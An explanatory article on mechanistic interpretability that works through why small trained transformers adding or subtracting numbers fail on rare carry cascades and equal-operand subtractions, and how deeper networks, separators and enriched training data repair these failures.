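# Mechanistic explanation of rare high-loss failures in small trained neural networks

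## What is a rare high-loss failure, and what counts as explaining it?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers to example inputs are mostly right, but nobody writes down the method the finished network uses. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that method from the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and answer. They have got furthest with small networks that do one thing, such as adding two numbers or checking whether brackets match. Some of these networks answer almost every input correctly but are badly wrong on a few rare ones. For several of them, researchers understand the learned method well enough to say which inputs fail and why.

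### How an average loses a failure

The loss is the penalty for a prediction. For a network that gives a probability to each possible answer, the usual loss on one input is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. A loss of 10 means that the network gave the right answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and gave almost all the remaining probability to wrong answers.

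Training reduces the average of this penalty over the training distribution, which is how often each kind of input appears during training. If one class of inputs appears once in 10,000 draws and has a loss of 10, it adds 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 to the average. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, report an average loss of 0.009 for a small network that adds five-digit numbers, and an extra 0.001 looks like noise beside that. Training also puts little pressure on the network to fix the failure, since eliminating it improves the average about as much as reducing the loss on every ordinary input by 0.001. Random testing isn't much help either, because it has a 90% chance of missing the class with 1,000 inputs and a 37% chance with 10,000.

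A rare high-loss failure is an input or class of inputs that seldom appears in the training distribution and has a loss far above the average.

Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, built a game that shows the effect clearly because its rules fix the correct probabilities for every input. Small networks see a series of boards and predict the category of the next one. Some boards flip a hidden switch, and neutral boards leave it alone. Depending on the switch, the correct probabilities for the three categories are (½, ¼, ¼) or (¼, ¼, ½). On ordinary play, the networks' average loss was within 0.0003 bits of a perfect predictor's. Tsiokos then constructed histories in which a switch-setting board precedes up to eight neutral ones. The worst error on these histories, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and correct probabilities, was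 about 0.25, as large as if the network had the switch in the wrong position. A neutral board comes up a quarter of the time, so eight in a row follow a given board only about once in 65,000 times, and ordinary play hardly ever tests the longest histories.

### Rare, absent and sought-out inputs

People often use "unusual input" for three different things: inputs that are rare in the training distribution, inputs that are missing from it, and inputs that an adversary searched for.

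In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report that about 3 in 10,000 sums of two ten-digit numbers have the longest carry cascades, in which a carry passes through column after column of digits summing to 9. Six-digit subtractions in which both numbers are the same are rarer, at one in a million, and an early version of their network answered them with −000000 instead of +000000. Their training runs cover between one and four million questions, so purely random data would have contained a handful of these subtractions at most.

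An out-of-distribution input is one that training never, or almost never, produces. If training uses only five-digit questions, for example, a six-digit question is out of distribution however long training lasts. Such inputs have zero weight in the average loss. Sampling from the training distribution for long enough will eventually turn up a rare failure, but never a failure on an input the distribution excludes.

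An adversary searches for an input that makes the network fail, often using the network's own weights as a guide, instead of sampling at random. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) treats such adversarial examples as well known, including for text, where small changes that preserve the meaning can be enough to cause a failure. The input found may be rare in the sampled distribution or absent from it. Either way, its low frequency no longer offers protection, because an adversary can deliberately trigger a failure that would occur once in a million random inputs.

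### What is inside the networks

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer receives its input as a row of tokens, which in arithmetic are usually single digits and signs. It turns each token into a list of numbers and then passes the row through one or more layers. The list at each position is the residual stream. Layers add to the stream and do not replace it, so, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, its final content is (leaving aside a rescaling step) a plain sum:

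final stream = initial token list + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

This is a great convenience for anyone taking the network apart, because each part's contribution is a separate term.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a set of weights over the row, summing to 1, and uses them to add a weighted mixture of the row's information to the stream. In a network that writes its answer from left to right, a head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the information collected at each position separately. To add two digits at different positions, the network therefore needs a head to bring them together, and it typically uses the MLP layer to combine them. The heads and layers that together carry out a task form a circuit.

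At the end, the network converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each possible token. It turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The logit margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the best wrong one. If there are only two possible answers and the margin is *m*, the loss is ln(1 + *e*^−*m*), so a margin of −10 gives a loss of almost exactly 10.

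Recurrent networks are simpler. They read the input one item at a time and keep a short list of numbers, the hidden state, which they update at each step. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that the Alignment Research Center published in January 2026, contains some that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Their update rule is

*h*(new) = ReLU(*W*ₕₕ *h*(old) + *W*ₕᵢ *x*)

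where *x* is the next number, the *W*s are tables of weights, and ReLU replaces negative values by zero. A third table turns the last hidden state into logits. For sequences of two numbers ARC give a version with hand-picked weights that is always right. Feed it 3 and then 5. After the 3 its hidden state is (3, 0). After the 5 the two entries become 5 − 3 = 2 and 3 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into (2, 0). The logits come out as 2 and −2, and the higher one points to the first position, where the smaller number stands.

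The trained counterpart, with ten weights, is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs. Its errors occur on pairs of nearly equal numbers, where the two logits almost tie, so they are not confident errors and the loss on each is only about 0.69.

### Removing parts and swapping them

Researchers can form a hypothesis about what a part does by looking at weights and activations, then test it with experiments on the running network. The cruder experiment is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, to see what the network can no longer do. In the addition network, Quirke and Barez replaced the output of one of three attention heads with its average. On questions that involve no carrying, the loss rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Ablating either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. Guessing uniformly among ten digits would give a loss of 2.3, so the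 network did worse than guessing without that head. This is good evidence that the head supplies the basic digit sum.

Ablation removes everything a component carries, relevant or not. Activation patching is more selective because it copies a component's output from a run on one input into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, and then runs it on the Colosseum sentence with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, the patched component carries information about which landmark it is. Patching components that deal only with English grammar, or with the fact that the answer should be a place, makes no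 difference because both sentences share those features.

Patching from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether a component is sufficient to restore it. Patching the other way tests whether the behaviour needs the component. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two can disagree. If an output requires both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, but breaking A alone ruins the output. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone recovers the output, but breaking A alone has no effect. They also stress that a patching result holds only for the kinds of prompt in the experiment. This is especially important for rare failures, because a circuit mapped on ordinary sums may work differently, or be only part of the explanation, on the sums that fail.

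### What an explanation has to contain

Listing the inputs on which a network fails is a useful way to document the failure, but the list covers only the inputs somebody tried and doesn't explain the cause. Barez and colleagues note that two networks can compute identical outputs in radically different ways, one by a robust method and the other by a brittle shortcut. We can't distinguish such networks from a list of their outputs.

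An explanation starts with an algorithm precise enough that a person could carry it out by hand and get the network's answer, including its mistakes. Quirke and Barez write theirs as pseudocode. The algorithm must then match the network part by part, because a different method could give the same results on the inputs tested so far.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the matching with a network that adds three numbers and the hypothesis that some location inside it holds the sum of the first two. To test this, one runs the network on 4, 5, 6, saves the activations at that location, and patches them into a run on 1, 2, 3. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. But the output would also be 12 if the location held the sum of the last two numbers, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Saving the activations from 4,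 5, 9 instead separates the two hypotheses, which then predict 12 and 15. Geiger and colleagues ask for agreement on every pair of inputs, which for three single-digit numbers means a million pairs.

Finally, the algorithm must yield a predicted failure set, the inputs on which it gives a wrong answer. This makes the explanation testable, because the network should fail on inputs inside the set, preferably with the same wrong answer as the algorithm, and should not fail on inputs outside it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) criticize the field for regularly presenting hypotheses as conclusions. The tests they recommend include explaining unusual failures and using an explanation to handcraft an input that fools the network.

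Tsiokos's study goes beyond listing failures but explains them only in part. The networks' misreadings cluster on boards close to the thresholds between categories. Supplying the exact sums as an extra input, with a separate input slot for each possible value, cut the misread boards to between 0 and 2 out of 24,435. Supplying the same sums as plain numbers left between 10 and 317. These results indicate that much of the trouble lies in how the networks obtain and encode the sums. However, Tsiokos does not offer a step-by-step algorithm and says that some failures remain unexplained.

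Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and components outside it may handle the edge cases. Such a partial explanation may be good enough for most purposes, but it is nearly useless for rare failures, because those are the edge cases. An average score for the explanation also hides this gap, just as the average loss hides the failure. Even causal scrubbing, a stricter test that scrambles whatever is irrelevant according to the explanation, usually averages its results.

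### Why the networks are small

Rare failures are far easier to study when a few lines of code can compute the right answer to the task. Quirke and colleagues chose addition and subtraction partly for this reason. There are 10 billion five-digit sums, and a program can generate any number of them, including those with long carries, along with their correct answers. Nobody can do the same for "write a helpful reply". Tsiokos's game is small enough to check every completed board. Small networks also let researchers inspect every head and layer.

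Even networks with a few hundred weights can be hard to understand fully. ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 weights, but it does not fully understand the next one it studied seriously, which has 432. Sharkey and colleagues compare well-studied small networks to the fruit flies and mice of biology, because many people can check each other's results on the same network. They also warn that a field that studies only toy networks may end up with methods that fail on the systems people use.

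## Why does a one-layer network that adds numbers fail on long carries?

Quirke and Barez studied a transformer with one layer and three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers. In their ICLR 2024 paper, they reported that their analysis had predicted high loss on a rare kind of question, sums with long carry cascades, and that experiments had then confirmed it.

### Adding from the left

A question such as 54321+77779= takes up twelve tokens, one for each digit and sign, and the answer 132100 takes up six more. The network writes the answer from left to right, so it has to produce the leading digit first, even though that digit can depend on the units. For example, 55555+44444 is 099999, but 55555+44445 is 100000. People avoid this problem by adding the units first and carrying leftwards.

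Quirke and Barez trained the network on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions (an appendix says 1.5 million), using a fresh batch at every step. The trained network has low loss on questions outside that sample, which rules out memorising. The questions were random, except that Quirke and Barez altered the generator to produce more long cascades because these are so rare, yet the network still did badly on them.

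Quirke and Barez plotted the training loss separately for each digit of the answer. The curves fall at different times and speeds, which suggests that the network learns each digit more or less independently. Loss on the units digit, which never needs a carry, quickly becomes low and steady. For the tens, hundreds and thousands digits, they also separated the cases that need a carry from those that don't. Loss starts equally high in both cases, then drops quickly for those without a carry and a little later for those with one. One would expect this lag if the network has to add two digits correctly before a carry is useful.

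### The sub-tasks of addition

Quirke and Barez also wrote down what any correct method of addition has to do. They number the columns from the right, starting at 0 for the units, and split the work into five sub-tasks:

- Base Add gives the last digit of a column's sum, ignoring carries. For 7 and 5 it gives 2.
- Make Carry 1 tells whether the column's two digits add up to 10 or more.
- Make Sum 9 tells whether they add up to exactly 9.
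- Use Carry 1 adds 1 to a column if the column to its right made a carry.
- Use Sum 9 handles a column that sums to 9 and receives a carry. The column becomes 10, so it passes the carry on.

Use Sum 9 is the hard case because it involves at least three columns. In 00555+00445, the units produce a carry, and the tens and hundreds both sum to 9, so the carry travels to the thousands. Each column's carry depends on the column to its right, so the natural order of calculation is right to left, opposite to the order in which the network writes the answer.

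The sub-tasks also differ in how much learning them reduces the loss. Quirke and Barez estimate that learning Base Add cuts it by about 50% and learning Use Sum 9 by about 5%. The network should therefore learn Base Add early, and perfecting Use Sum 9 should reduce the loss only slightly.

### Which columns each step reads

Quirke and Barez tested when the network computes the sum by replacing its internal activations with zeros at one token position at a time. Zeroing a position before the equals sign left the average loss at 0.07. The loss rose to 0.32 when they zeroed the equals sign's position, and higher still, up to 1.18, for each of the next five. Zeroing the last position made no difference. So the network doesn't start adding while it reads the second number, and computes the answer in six steps, one for each answer digit.

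They repeated the experiment on 100 handmade questions and 64 random ones and recorded which digits went wrong. Disabling one step usually made one digit wrong. For example, disabling the step after the equals sign made only the ten-thousands digit wrong in 97 questions, and the next most common error pattern occurred in 7.

The attention patterns show where each step gets its information. Each head looks at the two question digits of a single column, and at the next step it moves one column to the right. The three heads look at neighbouring columns. When the network works out the thousands digit (column 3), one head reads column 3, another reads column 2 and the remaining one reads column 1. Quirke and Barez describe their jobs as follows:

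| Head | Column it reads | What it supplies | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 3 | Base Add | 10 |
| Second | 2 | Make Carry 1 or Make Sum 9, or neither | 3 |
| First | 1 | Make Carry 1 | 2 |

The MLP layer then combines the three results. Quirke and Barez propose that the layer stores the right digit for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, like a lookup table. They argue that the layer is large enough to hold this table, but acknowledge that they have not proven by experiment that it does.

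The evidence for the heads is better, although uneven. Ablating the third head raised the loss on questions without carries to 3.7. An appendix has different figures for what seems to be the same experiment (4.7 for the important head, 0.016 and 0.062 for the others) and numbers the important head differently, perhaps because the figures come from another training run. Either way, one head does nearly all of Base Add. But the experiment used only questions without carries, so it can't show what the other two heads contribute.

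For those heads, Quirke and Barez rely mainly on how much ablating each one affects the thousands digit. The third head's removal does the most damage, the second's less and the first's very little. The proposed algorithm would produce this order because column 3 always matters, while column 2 makes a carry in 45% of random questions. Column 1 changes the answer only if column 2 sums to 9 and column 1 makes a carry, which happens in 4.5%.

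A head probably can't work out a carry by itself, though. If it divides its attention evenly between two digits, its output is the sum of one vector for each digit. Suppose one entry of that output had to be 1 when the digits sum to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. Since 0+0, 0+1 and 0+9 make no carry, the digits 0, 1 and 9 would each have to contribute zero to that entry. The entry would then also be zero for 1+9, which does make a carry. Uneven attention might get around this, but it seems more likely that the heads pass the digits of three columns to the MLP layer, which works out the carries. Either way, the network fails on cascades because of which columns each step reads.

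Quirke and Barez also trained a second network with a different random starting point and training procedure. Its heads read the columns the same way. An automated search identified the sub-tasks that some of its components perform, but not the purpose of others.

### Two sums, column by column

The paper's pseudocode condenses all this into a short rule. Write *S*ₖ for the sum of the two question digits in column *k*. Then

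answer digit *k* = the last digit of (*S*ₖ + *c*)

where *c* is 1 if *S*ₖ₋₁ is 10 or more, or if *S*ₖ₋₁ is exactly 9 and *S*ₖ₋₂ is 10 or more. Otherwise *c* is 0. The rule works out each digit afresh and keeps nothing from one digit to the next. (The printed loop runs once per question digit, so both numbers need an extra zero in front if it is to produce the sixth digit of the answer.)

In 45+55, the units sum to 10, the tens to 9 and the hundreds to 0. For the hundreds digit, the tens sum to 9 and the units to 10, so *c* is 1 and the digit is 1. For the tens digit, the units carry 1, and 9+1 leaves 0. The units digit is 0, so the answer is 100, which is correct.

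In 445+555 there is one more column that sums to 9:

| Column | Its sum | Sum one column to the right | Sum two columns to the right | *c* | Digit written | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 10 | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule gives 0000 instead of 1000. It misses the carry into the thousands digit because that carry starts in the units, three columns away, and the rule uses only digits up to two columns to the right.

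The paper describes the predicted failures in words and by example, but they can also be derived from the rule. The rule can fail only if the column to the right of the digit being computed sums to 9, because any other sum determines the carry by itself. If that column does sum to 9, the next column to the right determines the carry unless it also sums to 9. The rule therefore fails exactly when both columns sum to 9 and a carry comes into them from the right.

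The rule also predicts which wrong answer the network will give. For 77778+22222 it gives 099000 instead of 100000. The carry passes through the tens column and the hundreds digit is correct, but every digit further left is computed as if no carry had arrived. The error is 1,000, the same as in 445+555. If the carry starts in column *j*, the rule's answer is too small by 10 to the power *j* + 3, which for five-digit numbers means 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. Comparing the network's wrong answers with these values would test the explanation much more strictly than counting the network's mistakes.

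### How often a random sum fails

The frequencies below are calculated from the pseudocode and do not appear in either paper on this network. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 45 add up to 10 or more, so in a random question a column sums to 9 with probability 0.1 and makes its own carry with probability 0.45.

A failure requires a column that produces a carry, with the next two columns to its left each summing to 9. The probability of this pattern starting at a given column is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0045. In a five-digit question, the carry can start in the units, tens or hundreds. No two of these cases can happen together, because one column would have to sum to both 9 and at least 10. So the total is 3 × 0.0045 = 0.0135, or 1.35% of questions.

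The failure becomes more common as the numbers get longer, because a cascade can start in more places. The same rule would be wrong on about 3.6% of ten-digit questions and 5.7% of fifteen-digit ones. Quirke and Barez report final training losses of 0.009, 0.011 and 0.031 for five, ten and fifteen digits. These losses also rise with length, but they average over all the answer digits and may rise for other reasons.

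Very long carry cascades are much rarer than a published table suggests. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025), a follow-up study, sorts five-digit sums by how far a carry has to cascade and gives the shares as about 5%, 21%, 34%, 28%, 11% and 2%. These match the chances that none, one, two, three, four or all five columns sum to 10 or more by themselves, which does not measure how far a carry cascades. In the paper's example for the hardest class, 11111+88889, only the units column makes a carry by itself, and the other four columns sum to 9. Such a sum has a probability of 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or about 1 in 22,000, far below 2%. The paper's figure of 3 in 10,000 for the longest cascades in ten-digit sums seems to contain the same error, since it equals 0.45¹⁰. A carry that starts in the units and passes through nine columns summing to 9 occurs in about 4.5 of every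 10 billion sums.

### Two descriptions of the same network

The follow-up study also describes the one-layer network in a way that doesn't fit the 2023 pseudocode. In one passage, Quirke and colleagues write that the network adds digit pairs and uses the carries those pairs make directly, but struggles when a carry has to pass through another column. Their example is 144+56 (they misprint the sum, which is 200), where the units make a carry and the tens sum to 9. A network limited to direct carries would miss the carry into the hundreds and write 100. But the 2023 pseudocode gets this question right, since it has a clause for exactly one 9. Quirke and colleagues end the passage by saying that the network could cascade a carry across two digits but not three or more, which agrees with the pseudocode.

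The two descriptions lead to different answers and very different failure rates:

| | 144+56 | 445+555 | 555+446 | Share of random five-digit sums wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 200 | 1000 | 1001 | 0 |
| 2023 pseudocode | 200 | 0000 | 0001 | 1.35% |
| Direct carries only | 100 | 0900 | 0901 | 17.4% |

If the network handles only direct carries, it makes an error whenever a column that sums to 9 is just to the left of a column that makes a carry. This happens in about one in six random questions.

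The measured accuracy strongly favours the pseudocode. Quirke and colleagues put the 2023 network's accuracy at about 99%. Their results table includes a one-layer, three-head, five-digit network that got 12,621 questions wrong per million, or 1.26%. That is close to the pseudocode's 1.35% and far from 17%. If the million questions were random, the remaining gap of nearly 900 questions is too large to be chance, which would account for a couple of hundred at most. So the pseudocode is a good approximation to the network but probably not an exact copy.

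A matching total is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because two networks can fail equally often on different questions. When the two columns to the right both sum to 9, the pseudocode assumes that no carry is coming. A rule that assumed the opposite would get the cascades right and fail on sums such as 441+551, where the hundreds and tens sum to 9 but the units make no carry. It would be wrong on about 1.45% of random questions. The authors found high loss on 445+555 and list 77778+22222 among the questions the network gets wrong. Both are cascades, so they fit the pseudocode and not the opposite rule.

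### Where the account is incomplete

Quirke and Barez say that the network uses a different method for the first two digits of the answer, but they have not worked out its details. All three heads are active at the equals sign, which their account of the middle digits would not require, and the loss on the leading digits falls faster and stays lower during training. They attribute this partly to the top column having no cascades. That claim can't be right, because in 05555+04445 the ten-thousands digit depends on a carry that passes through three columns.

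Under the pseudocode, the thousands digit is wrong in 0.45% of random questions, and each of the two digits to its left is wrong in about 0.5%. If the unexplained method handled the leading digits perfectly, only the thousands-digit errors would remain, and the network would fail on 0.45% of questions. The network that Quirke and colleagues tested failed on 1.26%, which suggests that it also gets the leading digits wrong on cascades.

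The published losses fit the explanation poorly. In the 2023 paper, the answer digit with the highest final training loss is the tens digit, at 0.046, which the pseudocode never gets wrong. The two leading digits are both below 0.001. But if the leading digit were wrong in 0.5% of questions, its average loss would be at least about 0.0035, because the right digit gets a probability of at most one half whenever the answer is wrong, which means a loss of at least 0.69. The mismatch may arise because training batches contain only 64 questions. If the figures come from the last batch or two, those batches may have included no cascades.

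The losses by type of question have a similar problem. Base Add questions have an average loss of 0.021, those that use an ordinary carry 0.001, and Use Sum 9 questions less than 0.001, so the supposedly hardest type looks the easiest. The table also combines simple Use Sum 9 questions, such as 45+55, with the cascades, which would be only about one in thirteen of them if the questions were random. Quirke and Barez call these values "not very informative". Their better evidence is the training curve for Use Sum 9, which fluctuates far more than the others, as expected if a few questions with very high loss keep appearing and disappearing.

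They explain the failure by assuming that a small network lacks the time and computing capacity to handle both ordinary carries and cascades accurately, and so favours the more common task. The network's layout gives this some support. With only one layer, the heads read the tokens but never the results of an earlier calculation, so the network can't pass a carry from one step to the next as a person would. Three heads that each read one column cover only three columns. A single head could in principle attend to every column, with ten times more weight on each column than on the one to its right, and so obtain the size of the whole sum. But the network would then have to be precise enough to tell 99,999 from 100,000, which is difficult. The two-layer networks that Quirke and colleagues trained later avoid this difficulty because their second layer can use results from the first.

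If each step reads only three columns, there is also a limit to how high the network's loss should be. When the two columns to the right both sum to 9, a carry arrives about half the time, and the step has no information about whether it will. Training penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the network would do best to split the probability almost evenly between two digits. Its loss on that digit would then be 0.6 to 0.8, which is far above its average of 0.009 but lower than the loss from a confident error. The loss would also be about as high on 441+551 as on 445+555, even though the pseudocode gets only the first sum right. Measuring the loss on both kinds of sum would show whether the network lacks information about the carry or has learned to assume that there isn't one.

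## Does knowing the cause make the failure repairable?

The one-layer network fails on long cascades because each step reads three neighbouring columns, and a carry can start further away. That suggests several repairs: more cascades in the training data, more heads to read with, or more room between the question and the first digit of the answer. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, tried all of these on one layer, and none of them reduced the loss significantly. (This is an early version of their follow-up study. The current revision, from 2026, has the title *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*.)

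### Repairs that failed on one layer

Raising the share of cascades sped up training but did not lower the loss. One would expect this if the step that writes a digit never receives the column where the carry starts. Extra examples can't supply that column. They could only change the network's guesses, which would move the errors from sums such as 445+555 to sums such as 441+551.

Using four or five heads did not help either, though it should have if reading too few columns were the whole problem. The ten-thousands digit of a five-digit sum depends on five columns, and five heads could read one each. A second obstacle is probably that a one-layer network has only one MLP layer, which would have to work out the state of every column and follow the chain between columns in a single stage. The lookup table that Quirke and Barez proposed for this layer has 60 entries for three columns, and would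 need 180 for four and 540 for five. Most of the new entries would cover combinations that hardly ever occur. But the study gives no figures for these attempts, so it isn't clear whether the extra heads ever read the distant columns.

The remaining attempt replaced the equals sign with the word "equals", which gave the network several more positions to compute at before it had to output the first digit. The extra positions don't help a one-layer network, because its heads can't read anything computed there.

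Extra positions can greatly help a deeper network. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, 2026) trained six-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the answer directly, leading digit first. With the digits written next to each other, the network got 1% of the answers exactly right. With a space between digits, three training runs reached 89%, 80% and 78%. In both formats, the training data contained an unusually large share of questions with many carries, so that alone was not enough.

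Each space in the answer sits just before a digit, and the network's state there comes to encode the carry for that digit. For two of the middle digits, the network first computes the carry at a neighbouring space and then copies it to the space before the digit. Satariyan and colleagues took pairs of questions with the same or nearly the same column sum but different carries, and copied the state at the space before the thousands digit from one question into the other. When they did this after the fifth of the six layers, the digit changed to match the copied carry in 84% of cases. They think the spaces help because each one gives the network a position it doesn't need for anything else, but they have not tested that against other explanations, and they trained only one network without spaces.

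### What a second layer adds

Adding a second layer repaired the adder, but only with enough heads. Two layers of two heads each did not reduce the loss significantly, and the smallest network that did had two layers of three heads each. A five-digit network of this shape made no errors on a million test questions, while the one-layer network made 12,621. The two-layer network uses 36 components and the one-layer network 21, counting each head and MLP layer separately at each token position.

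Heads in the second layer can read what the first layer has computed at other positions. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found that the first layer of separately trained two-layer networks mostly adds the digits in each column. The second layer's attention then determines which positions need a carried one, and the final MLP layer adds it. This fits the view that addition takes two stages, but it does not prove that a single layer could never do the addition.

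The two-layer adder introduces a carry state with three possible values. A column that sums to 10 or more has state 1 because it always makes a carry. A column that sums to 8 or less has state 0. A column that sums to 9 is uncertain, written U here, because it makes a carry only if it receives one. In the units column, a sum of 9 has state 0 because that column never receives a carry.

Quirke and colleagues call the rule for combining neighbouring columns TriAdd. If the left column has the state *x* and the column or columns to its right have the combined state *y*, then

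TriAdd(*x*, *y*) = *y* if *x* is U, and *x* otherwise.

A definite state on the left settles the matter, and an uncertain one takes its value from the right. For 555+448 this gives:

| Column | Digits | Sum | State | Carry it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 and 8 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 and 4 | 9 | U | TriAdd(U, 1) = 1 |
| Hundreds | 5 and 4 | 9 | U | TriAdd(U, 1) = 1 |

In 555 + 448, the units sum to 13, which leaves 3 and carries 1. The tens and hundreds each sum to 9, so the incoming carry makes each 10, which leaves 0 and carries 1. The carry out of the hundreds becomes the thousands digit, and the answer is 1003. The one-layer rule misses that last carry and gives 0003. If the second number is 444, the units also sum to 9. No column then produces a carry, and the answer is 0999.

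The columns can be combined in any order. Combining the hundreds and tens first gives TriAdd(U, U) = U, and combining that with the units gives 1 as before. This matters for a network that reads the hundreds before the units. The rule in the main text of the 2024 version instead turns two uncertain columns into "no carry", which works only if the calculation starts at the units. An appendix has a table that keeps the uncertainty.

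The five-digit network that Quirke and colleagues mapped in detail starts computing before it has read the whole question. As it reads each of the hundreds, tens and units digits of the second number, it computes the state of that column. At the equals sign, it computes the states of the remaining two columns and produces the leading digit. The one-layer network did not start computing until the equals sign.

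Quirke and colleagues rejected two other accounts before this one. The first kept the one-layer network's yes-or-no sub-tasks and listed every possible cascade, but this seemed to need more components than the network uses before the first digit. In the second, the network stored each column's whole sum, from 0 to 18, and worked out all the answer digits at the equals sign. But experiments showed that the network still calculates each column's digit sum at the step that writes the digit.

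The repaired network also keeps some of the old method. Activation patching indicated that, when writing the hundreds digit, the network recalculates the carry from the two tens digits and uses the carry it has already worked out for the tens column only where the two carries differ. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the network learned this direct calculation early, reaching about 90% accuracy, and later learned to correct it.

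Another way to remove the difficulty is to have the network write the units digit first, so that each new digit needs only a fixed amount of information, however long the cascade. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that the answer digit just written, together with the two question digits above it, determines the next carry. For example, if those question digits sum to 9, there was a carry if the answer digit is 0 and no carry if it is 9. Networks that write the answer in reverse still have weaknesses. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tested them on sums of two, three or four numbers in which every column makes the largest possible carry. They remained generally accurate, but their accuracy fell as the number of operands rose.

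### Subtraction and the minus sign before zero

Subtraction has the same structure as addition. A column borrows from its left neighbour if its top digit is smaller than its bottom digit, and doesn't if the top digit is larger. If the digits are equal, it borrows only if the column to its right borrows from it. In 1000−0001, the units borrow and the tens and hundreds pass the borrow along, so the answer is 0999. When the first number is smaller than the second, the roles of the two numbers swap.

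The sign makes the task harder because the network writes it before any digit, so it has to work out early which number is larger. It can do this with the same three states, because the leftmost column with unequal digits decides the comparison. If the two numbers are identical, there is no such column, and every state is uncertain. An early version of the network answered these questions with −000000.

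In the 2026 revision, Quirke and colleagues report fixing the failure by training on more examples of the rare cases. They raised the share of identical six-digit pairs from 0.0001% to 0.6%, which in batches of 64 questions means going from about one pair in 15,600 batches to one in every two or three. They did the same for the other known edge cases, and enriched questions now make up 60% of the training data.

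The networks may also use a shortcut that makes the sign harder to get right. Some of their components are active at the first digit of the question. Quirke and colleagues suggest that these components provide a hint about the sign, since a first number that begins with 8 or 9 is more likely to be the larger one. The hint is sometimes wrong, and later components then have to outweigh it. By the same logic, the low first digit in 100000−100000 would favour a minus sign, even though comparing the columns ends in a tie.

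Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, tested whether the kind of example matters when enriching the data or whether any extra training would do. Shintani trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two two-digit numbers and then tried to repair their failures on three-digit sums. In two-digit sums the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, and the networks treated it as a marker for a carry rather than an ordinary digit. On one set of test questions, the logit of the marker digit was 288 higher than that of the correct digit. After extra training on duplicates of familiar questions, which served as a control, the gap was 336. After the same amount of training on examples aimed at the mistake, the correct digit's logit was 110 higher than the marker digit's.

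Even so, the share of completely correct answers rose from almost zero to only 2.5% to 4.5%. The networks now often got the top two digits right but the lower digits wrong. Training on examples that combined the lower digits with the correct upper ones raised that share to between 54% and 70%, compared with 31% to 42% for a control. In a larger network, most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit, and a further set of examples raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%.

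The networks initially failed when the same two-digit sums had an extra zero in front, so Shintani's first repair was to add that format to the training data. Accuracy on the new format rose from 0.1% to 44%, but accuracy on the original format fell from 92% to 59%. Shintani diagnosed each problem from wrong answers, logits and attention patterns, without reconstructing a full circuit. That was enough to choose useful training examples, though it took several rounds because each failure became visible only after the previous one was fixed.

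### How well the circuit explains the repaired networks

The 2026 revision covers 46 trained networks, 29 of which make fewer than 10 errors per million questions. Quirke and colleagues found a shared circuit in the accurate ones. This is better evidence than finding the circuit in a single network, because networks with different random starting points could have learned different methods.

The less accurate networks are a reminder that the recipe doesn't always work. The 2024 version lists 21 networks, and four of them made 10 or more errors per million on addition or subtraction:

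| Network | Addition errors per million | Subtraction errors per million |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, five digits | 12,621 | not trained |
| Two layers, ten digits | not trained | 6,672 |
| Three layers, ten digits | 2 | 295 |
| Four layers, six digits, with a copied adder restored every 100 steps | 17 | 3,120 |

A model with two layers and three heads made no errors in a million ten-digit additions, but a model of the same shape got 0.67% of ten-digit subtractions wrong. Quirke and colleagues do not explain this difference, which one might not have expected, since subtraction needs the same kind of chain as addition.

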